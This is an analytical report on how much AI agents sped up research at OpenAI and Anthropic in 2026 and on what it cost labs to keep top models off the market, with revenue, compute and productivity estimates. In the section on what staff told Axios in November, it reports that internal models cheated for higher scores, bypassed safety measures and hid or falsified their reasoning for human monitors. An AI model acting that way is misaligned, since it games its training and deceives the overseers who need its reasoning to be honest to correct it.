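On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to figures OpenAI published with the announcement, its median researcher by agent use relied on agents only modestly at the start of the year, but by mid-August was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the API prices customers pay. OpenAI's own cost may be much lower.

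Before June, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation together ran for fewer hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, or 24.8 hours for each eight-hour day. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the figure measures running time and includes agents that other agents launched.

An hour of agent time may be worth much more than an hour of a researcher's time, because an agent can fix in two hours what would take a person days. It may also be worth nothing, if the agent spends it on a mistake. If an hour of each were worth the same, OpenAI's research labour would have grown to 4.1 times its human labour, and research would go about 2.2 times as fast by Ryan Greenblatt's formula. That looks close to METR's result, but only because of the assumption that the hours are worth the same, which nobody has tested.

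OpenAI also had an AI classifier judge how often agents succeeded on tasks whose outcomes it could check. Success rates generally rose between January and July across several levels of difficulty. But over the latest six months, researchers still stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

The kinds of work agents do also changed. In January, researchers mostly used agents to write code for research and infrastructure. By August, agents were also giving much more technical help and monitoring more training runs. OpenAI's researchers now post less often in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and one team has stopped holding help sessions. High-level planning is still a very small share of the agents' output, which fits OpenAI's statement that people still set the research priorities.

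The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August. OpenAI links the rise to its coding agents but adds that its available compute had also grown significantly since 2025, so the agents don't account for all of it. The company expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind measures like these and has not used them to estimate research speed.

### Feeling faster

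Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic's best-known figure is an eightfold rise in code merged per engineer, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

In March, Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should have kept people from counting the new and less useful things AI lets them do. Anthropic still thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

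Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold productivity gain as one Anthropic would be just as happy to replace with having no AI and technical staff who worked four times as fast at everything, including coding, thinking and meetings. Redwood Research considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were helping that much.

Kwa recounts a 2025 METR experiment in which open-source developers thought AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down by about 20%. The tools have improved enormously since then, and Anthropic's staff have far more practice with them, so the same error is unlikely today. But the developers were wrong even about the direction of the effect, on work they had just done.

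Estimates also depend on whether people are asked about speed or value. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers reported that AI gave them a median gain of 3 times in speed, but only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. A person may finish a task much faster even if the task isn't worth much.

By October 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting still larger gains. In informal emoji polls on Slack, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Even if every vote was accurate, the figure would measure researcher uplift, and the speedup in the company's model progress would be much smaller.

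### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

Kwa's model, published in July, treats a researcher's output as the product of code and everything else:

output = code^β × other work^(1−β),

where β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Kwa's uplift of 2.83 from eight times the code assumes that coding filled half the job. If it filled only a third, β is 1/3 and output merely doubles. Kwa settled on one half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he is quite unsure of it.

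The number of lines may also exaggerate how much useful code there is. In METR's 2025 experiment, ten developers who did some tasks with AI and some without wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central figure. Dividing by 1.83 reduces the estimate from eight times as much code to about 4.4 times. When he also assumes that AI helps less with the most important code, researcher uplift falls to between 1.84 and 2.08.

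But the eightfold figure covers only code. If AI also made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as productive, uplift would rise to 3.22. Kwa's central estimate for coding agents alone is about 2.5.

Greenblatt's formula shrinks each of these gains again when compute is held constant. All four rows below start from eight times as many lines of code.

| Assumption | Researcher uplift | Research speedup, same compute |
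|---|---|---|
| Coding filled a third of the job | 2.00 | 1.46 |
| Coding filled half, and AI code is 1.83 times as wordy | 2.09 | 1.50 |
| Coding filled half | 2.83 | 1.77 |
| Coding filled half, and AI makes other work 1.3 times as productive | 3.22 | 1.90 |

One objection is that multiplying code and other work is too generous. If each new piece of code needs a fixed amount of thought and checking, researchers with plenty of code will run out of time to think about it and check it. Anthropic ran into this problem when human code review became a bottleneck. Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole can get. If half of a researcher's job stayed as slow as before and code was useless without it, even instant coding could at most double their output.

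Kwa replies that in such a world researchers would stop at writing twice as much code, because any more would be useless to them. They actually write eight times as much, which suggests that the additional code has some value. He finds that uplift stays close to 2.8 across a wide range of assumptions about how well code can substitute for other work.

The reply depends on researchers dividing their time sensibly. Kwa admits that they may not, since writing code with AI is fun and his colleagues at METR have used it for things like redoing a project's entire statistical method for one check. So the eightfold figure is decent evidence that uplift at Anthropic was around 2 or more by the second quarter of 2026, but poor evidence for a more exact estimate.

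### Working backwards from a doubling

Cotra works backward, asking how much faster researchers must have become if AI doubled the pace of progress. She includes a step missing from Kwa's calculation. Models improve both because researchers find better methods and because labs train on more compute, and faster researchers directly affect only the methods.

Suppose that before AI helped, better methods and more training compute each added one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while compute still adds one, methods must add three, so they must improve three times as fast. If methods had originally added two units for every one from compute, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra also estimates about 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the speedup and AI's share in it are both uncertain.

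Cotra then assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter about equally in finding better methods. Labour must then rise by the square of the gain, or between 4 and 9 times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and a faster lab uses them up sooner. She thinks Anthropic's researcher uplift may have had to reach about 10 after several months to sustain the higher pace.

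Cotra notes that her number is close to the 12 in the Slack polls. The match is weak evidence, because she calls her number very uncertain and poll respondents were asked for little more than an impression.

The same step lowers Kwa's estimate. If methods improved 1.77 times as fast and training compute grew as before, overall capabilities would improve only about 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. The corresponding estimate from METR's figures for October is about 1.8. The difference could arise because Anthropic's models improved between the spring and the autumn, and because Kwa's estimate leaves out most of what AI does besides coding. But the index may also exaggerate the acceleration, or AI's share in it may be smaller than METR guesses.

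Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year, according to Mowshowitz. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either. They changed their minds after seeing Anthropic's internal data, and that change gives the redacted evidence some weight even for people who can't see it.

### The part of the speedup that depends on withholding

A lab deciding whether to release its best model needs to know how much extra speedup it would get from withholding it, but none of these figures measures that. METR compared Anthropic's pace in two periods, the staff polls compared work with AI to work without it, and OpenAI counted how much its agents ran. Measuring the extra speedup would require comparing a lab's research pace with a model it keeps private to its pace with the same model after putting it on sale.

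Anthropic's research pace roughly doubled in a year when it was selling models throughout, so a lab can evidently speed up its research a lot while serving customers. But Anthropic also held back some models, including Mythos Preview, and nobody outside the company can tell how much selling and withholding each contributed to the faster pace.

Two of the unreleased models on METR's graph share dates with public models, and dprkay takes each pair to be different versions of the same underlying model. The scores within each pair differ by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. If dprkay is right, the public versions of these two models would have been nearly as good for researchers. Other unreleased models may be much further ahead.

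The extra speedup may also be too small for this kind of study to detect. Even the 17% gain from giving researchers all the chips that serve customers would only raise a pace of 2 to 2.34, well within METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The labs could check more directly whether releases slow their research. Anthropic and OpenAI know when each model reached their staff and when it went on sale, how many chips they moved to serving customers at launch, and which researchers left their projects to prepare the product. If experiments slowed around each launch and picked up afterwards, the size of the dip would give a rough estimate of how much research a release displaces. The estimate would still miss any benefit from keeping rivals away from the model, because that would show up in the rivals' pace, not the lab's.

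## What did it cost labs in 2026 to keep a top model off the market?

Labs kept several of their best models off general sale in 2026, at first for no more than about two months at a time. Their published revenue figures don't show a loss from this, but the labs sold other strong models throughout and were growing so fast that a moderate loss would be hard to see in quarterly results.

### Mythos Preview, April to June

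Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April but said, in a statement that Willison quotes, that it did not plan to make the model generally available. The company considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous. It still published a 244-page model card, or technical description. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never published a model card for a model it wasn't selling.

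Anthropic gave the model to a group of large organisations so that they could fix flaws in critical software before attackers found them. The launch partners in this effort, *Project Glasswing*, included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia, and Anthropic later added about 150 more organisations. Anthropic promised $100 million in usage credits. If the partners used all of them, it gave away usage worth a little under 1% of its second-quarter revenue, and the computing probably cost less than that.

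Anthropic's sales grew very fast without the model. Labs often report a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Axios reported that Anthropic had aimed for a run rate of $30 billion by the end of 2026 and reached it eight months early. The figure passed $47 billion in May, according to *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026). In the meantime, Anthropic was holding back its best model while its main rival, OpenAI, released GPT-5.5.

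A shortage of chips may explain why Anthropic lost so little. In a draft post it published by accident, the company called Mythos "very expensive" to serve and said it would have to make the model much more efficient before any general release. The Information, which reported on the draft, added that Claude had become less reliable because Anthropic's servers couldn't keep up with demand. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd expected a lack of computing power to slow the company's sales growth.

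When all its chips are in use, a lab can sell a new model only by taking chips from an old one. Mythos Preview cost five times as much as Opus 4.6, so Todd guesses that it was about five times as large. If it also needed five times as much computing power per token, a chip would earn the same from either model, and Anthropic would lose no immediate revenue by withholding Mythos. If Mythos sold for only twice the price of Opus, a chip running it would earn 40% as much as one running Opus, so releasing it would reduce revenue. This calculation leaves out customers who might have come to Anthropic for Mythos and stayed, and it applies only while the lab has no spare chips.

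Anthropic had two plausible reasons for holding the model back. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* lists both among the competing theories, giving danger as the official reason and the cost of running the model as the unofficial one.

On June 9, Anthropic put Fable 5, a Mythos-level model, on general sale with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes how quickly the company changed course after saying in the spring that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to vetted partners.

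### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On June 12, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government issued an export-control order requiring Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the country. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the technique had exposed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

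The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. When a lab chooses to withhold a model, its researchers can still use it, but this order took the model away from some of Anthropic's researchers, so it could have hurt the company's research as well as its sales.

Customers could still use all of Anthropic's other models, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

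Anthropic had forecast $10.9 billion in revenue for the quarter, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*, and took in more than $11.5 billion. It had also told investors that its annual run rate would exceed $50 billion by the end of July. The next published figure after May's $47 billion was $65 billion, or about $5.4 billion a month by Morningstar's calculation.

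These figures can't rule out a loss. At a run rate of $47 billion, Anthropic would take in about $2.4 billion in 19 days. Losing a tenth of that to the suspension would have cost it about $240 million, or 2% of the quarter's revenue. The company beat its forecast by more than twice that amount. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* notes that the two run-rate readings were about two and a half months apart, too far to isolate the effect of 19 days. It also argues that customers can't come to depend on a model in three days. A lab that withdrew a model after six months might lose far more, because customers would have built products on it.

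In *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), a forecaster at FutureSearch estimated the damage while the suspension was still in force. The median forecast for Anthropic's run rate in May 2027 was $93 billion, the same as before the order. The forecast for Claude Code rose from $20 billion to $21 billion because the tool ran on older models that the order didn't affect. The forecaster considered a delay to Anthropic's IPO a greater risk than a fall in demand.

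Anthropic described the suspension in its prospectus but did not estimate the resulting loss. It warned that similar actions could harm its reputation with customers and investors. The filing's phrase "material revenue losses" refers to an earlier dispute, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). In that dispute, the president ordered federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models.

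That earlier ban also provided rare data on customers switching away from a lab. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. Evidently, even a very large organisation can replace most of a lab's services within about four months. But the department was ordered to switch, and it had to give up all of Anthropic's models, not just the newest.

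### GPT-5.6 and Astra at OpenAI

While Fable 5 was unavailable, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but didn't release it to the public. Sam Altman told staff that the model would go first to a small group of partners, according to The Information. OpenAI said it was limiting the preview at the government's request and planned a general release "in the coming weeks".

For a few days at the end of June, both labs' newest models were off the general market, so customers who lost Fable 5 couldn't switch to GPT-5.6. The government had made both labs hold their models back, which presumably limited how much either could gain from the other's absence.

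Labs that the US government didn't restrict could still have gained. In *The AI Industry as You Know It Died Today*, the newsletter writer Alberto predicted that the restrictions would tear apart the Western AI industry while Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Z.ai caught up. In August, Lipschultz and Metz wrote that DeepSeek was taking a growing share of the market, but it may have been gaining customers for other reasons, such as price. Anthropic and OpenAI both kept growing quickly.

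In August, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. This time the lab acted alone. Anthropic said it did not need to pause as long as it followed its own safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Andrew Freedman, who helps run the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that market pressure would partly determine how long such efforts lasted.

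On September 1, OpenAI said it would release Astra soon but would at first limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, and warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. Anthropic took advantage by releasing updated versions of Fable and Mythos at almost the same time. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the new models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, and some users would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interruptions.

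OpenAI's sales show no obvious cost from delaying Astra. Its run rate was over $40 billion by mid-August and about $50 billion at the end of September. The September figure still disappointed the market, where people had speculated about nearly $70 billion, according to *Anthropic营收增速下滑，AI股遭抛售，市场重新审视增长与资本开支* (吕, 2026). Blaming the delay for the $20 billion gap would be a mistake, since the higher figure was a guess and the delay lasted only a few weeks.

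### Models that stayed in-house

Anthropic's August risk report describes an internal-only model, which the company calls Model 2. Staff used it heavily for coding, long tasks and generating data, and Anthropic said it was a noticeable improvement for many kinds of internal work. The company told Axios that it routinely trained exploratory versions of models that it didn't intend to sell (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

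On September 8, OpenAI disclosed that it had used a private model stronger than Astra to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The research version of Claude behind the Riemann proof was also unavailable to customers.

Nobody can calculate what the labs lost by not selling these models, because the models had no price and the labs haven't published what it costs to run them. A model that can prove famous theorems may also be a poor product if it is slow, expensive or unreliable at office work. The labs had Fable and Astra to sell, so a customer who wanted the private models couldn't switch to a better model unless another lab released one.

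### Why a lasting absence would cost more

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview for about two months before selling a similar model, and Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. A lab can't infer from these cases what would happen if it kept its best models in-house for a year while rivals kept releasing theirs.

A better guide is what happens to a lab whose released models fall behind. Customers can't use a private model, so it makes little difference to them whether the lab has fallen behind or is holding back. After Google overtook OpenAI in late 2025, Google's parent company took some of OpenAI's consumer market. OpenAI missed its internal revenue and user targets during this period, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Axios.

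OpenAI's revenue still grew three to four times a year by Todd's estimate, compared with about ten times for Anthropic. If two labs started with equal sales and one grew 3.5 times in a year while the other grew 10 times, the slower lab's share of their combined sales would fall from 50% to 3.5/13.5, or 26%, even though its revenue had more than tripled. In a market growing this fast, a lab that fell behind might lose much of its share before its revenue stopped rising. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't start with equal sales, though, and Todd thought Anthropic's growth might slow now that it had caught up.

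The lost share would matter more once market growth slowed, because the lab would then have to win customers back from rivals. It could also matter immediately if the lab had promised to buy computing power on the assumption that its sales would keep pace.

Anthropic's third quarter is harder to interpret. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue rose to $17 billion but the company returned to an operating loss. Anthropic added about $5.5 billion of quarterly revenue, down from $6.8 billion in the second quarter, even though Fable 5 was on sale throughout the third quarter and Anthropic had sold its best models for only three days of the second.

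Some customers may have hesitated after June because they had seen how suddenly Fable could disappear. But Mowshowitz blames weaker models rather than the suspension, since people disliked several recent Opus models and Astra was impressive. Anthropic also required customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days so it could look for attempts to bypass the safeguards. It admitted in June that this policy hurt it with customers, and in September it introduced a way to monitor business use without storing the data.

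A lab can also lose customers by restricting a model that is on sale. A lab choosing between withholding a model and releasing it with heavy safeguards has to count those losses against release, which makes withholding look somewhat less expensive by comparison.

Labs can also withhold only some of a model's abilities. Anthropic has sold Fable to everyone since July while keeping the less restricted Mythos models for vetted organisations. Mythos 5.1 remained limited in the same way, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. This arrangement has lasted far longer than the periods when a top model was off the market entirely, probably because most customers have little use for the abilities Anthropic withholds. A lab that withheld a model for its research value couldn't separate its abilities so neatly, since the coding skills that help researchers are the ones customers pay most for.

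Weekly data would give a much better estimate of these costs than quarterly revenue. Some services route programmers' requests to models from many companies, so a sudden fall in Claude's share of their traffic after June 12 would suggest switching. This evidence would be limited, because people who use such services can change models more easily than a bank that has spent months testing one. A survey would need to ask businesses whether they had moved work to another lab, how much, and whether they moved it back when Fable returned.

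### What staff told Axios in November

On November 24, Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. People inside and outside the companies were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for in-house use only. Some wanted to go further and stop training new models, while others thought researchers could fix the problems.

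They worried about control. Models trained by trial and error learn to cheat for higher scores, sometimes by bypassing safety measures. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models had also shown patterns of hiding their reasoning or writing a false version of it for human monitors. These problems remain when a lab keeps a model in-house, which may be why the debate extended to training.

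OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that its responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models, and that it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". In these replies, neither company committed to keeping its best models in-house or ruled out doing so.

Several employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. They evidently thought withholding models would be expensive, despite strong spring sales. The cost would probably be lower if both labs stopped releasing their best models at about the same time, as happened briefly in June. Customers would then have fewer alternatives, though Google, Meta or a Chinese lab could still offer them something better. Some of Mills's sources also saw a compromise in which labs keep the models private but sell products built on them.

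### The reasons labs gave

| Model | Off general sale | Main reason | What the main rival was doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April to June, when Fable 5 replaced it | Safety, with high running costs as a second reason | OpenAI released GPT-5.5 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 12 to July 1; Mythos 5 stayed limited | Government order | OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 from late June |
| GPT-5.6 | From late June, for a limited preview | Government request | Anthropic couldn't sell Fable 5 until July 1 |
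| Astra | August to September | Safety | Anthropic kept selling Fable 5 |
| Model 2 | No release planned as of August | Routine research and development | OpenAI was delaying Astra |
| Models behind the proofs | Unreleased in autumn 2026 | Safety, according to insiders | Both labs had stronger private models |

None of the labs has publicly said that it kept a model off the market to speed up its research. The closest case is Model 2, which Anthropic used heavily for its own work and called part of its normal research process. But the company described it as one of many experiments it never meant to sell.

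Anthropic probably didn't hold back Mythos Preview mainly to keep a powerful research tool from its rivals, since it gave Google access for security work. It did restrict how customers could use its June models for machine-learning research, which angered developers. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* called the ability to decide who gets frontier models "a new form of power".

A lab's silence about research speed is only weak evidence that speed doesn't matter in its decision to withhold a model. Safety is easier to defend in public, and a lab that announced it was keeping a model to get ahead would invite rivals to do the same. In several of these cases, staff kept using the model whatever the reason for withholding it, so the lab could gain some research advantage without planning to.

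## Can a lab pay for its computing power without selling its best model?

Anthropic could probably pay its computing bills for about two years without selling anything, because it has raised far more from investors than it has spent. OpenAI would need new money much sooner. It is on track to spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Google, Meta and SpaceX can use money from their other businesses.

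A lab needs access to chips as well as the money to pay for them. Anthropic rents many of its chips from companies that compete with it, and new data centres take years to build.

### Where the chips come from

Google, Meta and SpaceX own large data centres. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing power, usually under contracts that run for years.

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to pay a minimum of about $121 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $45 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the computing capacity, but pays only as the suppliers deliver it. If it stopped selling its best model, it would still have to pay for the chips its customers had used, but its researchers could use them instead.

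Some suppliers also invest in the lab. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Amazon has invested $8 billion through notes that convert into shares. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that Amazon has also offered a credit line, which becomes available as Amazon delivers computing power.

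These deals help a lab get chips before it has the revenue to pay for them, but they also make it dependent on rivals. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs". All three are also customers for Anthropic's models, so they might object if Anthropic kept its best one to itself.

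Anthropic also rents computing from SpaceX, which develops the Grok models. Willison (2026) quotes a SpaceX filing on their first agreements, under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Either company can end these agreements with 90 days' notice. By October, Anthropic had signed deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of computing. If SpaceX decided it needed the chips for Grok, Anthropic's savings would not help much in the first few months. IDC (2026) counts more than 220,000 Nvidia chips at the SpaceX site covered by the first deal, and notes that such sites take years to secure and build.

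Anthropic has started to equip its own data centres under a programme called Anthropic Direct. Partners find the land and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic will pay them $125.2 billion in rent over five years. Tully reports that in some cases Anthropic will buy the chips itself. It has also written software that moves work between different makes of chip, so it can switch suppliers more easily.

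Chips may be getting easier to find. Rental prices used to fall by about 30% a year, but Todd found that they rose 30% in four months in early 2026. By December, The Information ran a headline about unsold servers and falling rental rates. A lab with cash could presumably rent more chips at short notice, though perhaps not hundreds of thousands in one place.

### Next year's bills

Anthropic's latest total for purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, comes from *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026). It is much larger than the $475 billion in cloud contracts because it includes leases and equipment. OpenAI's figure is a plan for computing and infrastructure from a July presentation described in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). The quarterly losses are from *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says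 ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $567 million | $13.5 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $900.9 billion committed, to 2045 | $856 billion planned, 2026 to 2030 |

Of Anthropic's total, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months from September 30, 2026. At the third quarter's pace, the company sells about $68 billion a year. So unless sales grow, it will owe slightly more than a dollar for every dollar it takes in. In the second quarter it spent only 48 cents on computing per dollar of revenue, down from $2.51 in early 2025, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*. (The comparison is a little unfair, because some of the new payments may be for equipment that will last for years.)

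Anthropic can also draw on its savings. By Parekh's figures, it had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, though Tully puts the amount about $10 billion lower. Its stock market listing in November raised more than $100 billion, which brings the total to roughly $232 billion using Parekh's figure.

A lab also has costs other than computing. In the second quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion, computing costs of $5.6 billion and an operating profit of about $1 billion, so it spent about $5 billion on everything else. At that rate, it would spend about $20 billion a year, some of it in shares rather than cash.

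With no sales, Anthropic would need about $91 billion in the first year. It has to pay another $381 billion for its commitments between then and the end of 2030. If those payments are spread evenly, it would need about $137 billion a year, and its savings would run out in the autumn of 2028.

So sales don't strictly have to cover any of next year's computing bill. But a lab that spent its savings this fast would have nothing left for 2029. To make them last until the end of 2030, four and a quarter years away, Anthropic would need (in billions of dollars)

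total costs = 451.6 + 4.25 × 20 ≈ 537,

sales = 537 − 232 ≈ 305, or about 72 a year.

Sales would then cover about 57% of Anthropic's costs, including about $40 billion of next year's computing bill. Since $72 billion is only slightly more than its current sales, Anthropic could meet its existing commitments through 2030 with almost no growth.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company bases its computing plans on a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay if demand falls short. If sales exceed that scenario, the surplus could pay for a period of withholding its best model. However, this calculation leaves out new computing contracts. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more computing power than it has already committed to buy. A lab whose sales had stopped growing might fall behind rivals that kept adding chips.

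OpenAI has less room to give up sales. It expects revenue of about $35 billion in 2026, when it plans to spend $45 billion more than it takes in, and $105 billion in 2027, when the gap would be $40 billion. Sales would therefore cover 44% of about $80 billion in spending in 2026 and 72% of about $145 billion in 2027.

Microsoft takes a fifth of OpenAI's revenue, according to *OpenAI's trillion-dollar question* (Mawson, 2026). If it still does in 2027, OpenAI will have $84 billion of sales revenue left to pay $124 billion of other costs, enough to cover 68% of them. If OpenAI pays for computing with the same mix of sales revenue and outside money as the rest of those costs, sales will have to cover about two thirds of its 2027 computing bill.

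That assumes sales triple in a year. If they only doubled, to $70 billion, and OpenAI spent as planned, it would have to find $75 billion elsewhere, and it is struggling to close a $20 billion funding round. Outsiders have paid for much of its growth so far. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion.

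OpenAI depends on more than these figures show. Its planned computing and infrastructure will cost an average of $171 billion a year, more than the company expects to spend in total in 2027. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts OpenAI's existing commitments through 2030 at $750 billion. Partners are financing much of the construction, and those who borrow to build data centres for OpenAI are presumably counting on its future sales.

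### How much of the computing goes to customers

OpenAI spent most of its computing budget on research even in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that the company spent about $7 billion on compute that year, roughly $5 billion of it on research and training and $2 billion on serving customers. Most of the research money went on experiments rather than the final training of released models.

Anthropic split its computing spending similarly in the first half of 2026, though the published figures don't quite agree. In *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, Zinner (2026) puts all computing and infrastructure at 55% of revenue, or about $9 billion, which is less than the $9.7 billion Kahn gives for research alone. Kahn's figure may include other research costs. If Zinner's total is right, the $2.4 billion spent on serving customers was about 27% of the computing bill, rather than the fifth that Kahn's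 figures imply.

Anthropic used about 15% of its compute in September 2026 to run Claude in-house, according to a 167-page letter that Leopold Aschenbrenner sent to his investors on November 24. Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI researcher who founded the investment fund Situational Awareness. *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026), a Chinese account of the letter, lists the figure among data from the leading labs. Anthropic is the fund's largest private investment, so Aschenbrenner has a reason to present the company's progress favourably.

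If customers still used about 27% of the lab's computing power in September, training and experiments used about 58%, and in-house use made up a little over a third of the computing power that ran Claude (15 of 42 percentage points).

This division may not last. According to the letter, token use by staff at the leading labs is doubling about every month. If Anthropic's supply of chips stayed the same and tokens got no cheaper to produce, in-house use would go from 15% to 30% in one month, slightly more than customers use now. A lab in that position would have to take chips from customers or from its own experiments. But serving customers brings in the money for the rest. In the first half of the year, Anthropic's sales were about 1.8 times its whole computing bill.

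### Companies with another business

Google and Meta make most of their money from advertising, and SpaceX sells rocket launches and satellite internet. None of them has to sell a model to stay in business. If one of them took the lead, it could keep its best model in-house for much longer than OpenAI could.

Google is the one recent example of a lab with both the strongest models and plenty of money, and it still released those models in late 2025. The releases won Google customers from OpenAI, and Axios reported that its "cash moat" also won over investors. But AI was speeding up research much less then than it does now, so Google had less to gain from keeping a model to itself.

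These companies also want good models for the products that pay for their research. If people used a rival's chatbot instead of searching on Google, Google could lose some of the advertising income that allows it not to sell models. A leading lab with a large business to protect may therefore have more reason than a small lab to release its best model. Its shareholders may also ask why it is spending so much on a model that nobody can buy.

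A company like Google could compromise by using the model internally, for example to choose advertisements or filter spam. Outsiders couldn't question it directly, so it would be hard to copy, and the company would still earn something from it. But running it for billions of users would take chips away from research.

SpaceX earns money by renting chips to Anthropic. Their first agreements bring in $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, and SpaceX trains Grok on other chips. A company that rents out chips can pay for its own AI research without selling a model at all, but it gives up the use of those chips, in this case to a competitor. SpaceX evidently values the rent more than what its own researchers would have done with the extra capacity.

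### Other ways to earn from a hidden model

A lab with no other business would have to replace the income from its best model. As a rough guide to what is possible, Anthropic has sales of about $68 billion a year at its third-quarter pace and a computing bill of $70.7 billion.

The simplest way for a lab to pay for its computing power is to keep selling its previous model. As long as that model is as good as anything rivals offer, it could bring in almost all of the $68 billion. Anthropic had a record second quarter even though it kept Mythos Preview off general sale for most of the quarter.

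A better model from a rival could change this within weeks. Anthropic has tried to keep customers by offering discounts for multi-year contracts, but in June it had only about $10.8 billion of sales under contract, less than two months' worth at the third quarter's pace. If a rival released a better model and Anthropic's monthly sales fell by a tenth every month for a year, it would take in about $37 billion that year, just over half of its computing bill. It could survive that year by drawing on its savings, but its monthly sales would by then be little more than a quarter of their old level.

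The lab could sell a smaller model, trained on the hidden model's outputs, instead of an old one. If the hidden model is far enough ahead, the smaller one might beat everything else on the market, and sales could stay level or even grow. The smaller model would also use fewer chips for each customer.

However, the lower running costs would not make up for a large price cut. Anthropic spends about $15 on serving for every $100 of sales, so even a model that cost nothing to run would offset a price cut of only about 15%. If a rival's release forced the lab to sell the small model at half the price, and usage did not rise, revenue would fall to $34 billion. The lab could respond by releasing a larger version, but that would release more of the capability it wanted to withhold. Rivals can also train their own models on a small model's outputs, which would give them some of the hidden model's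 skills.

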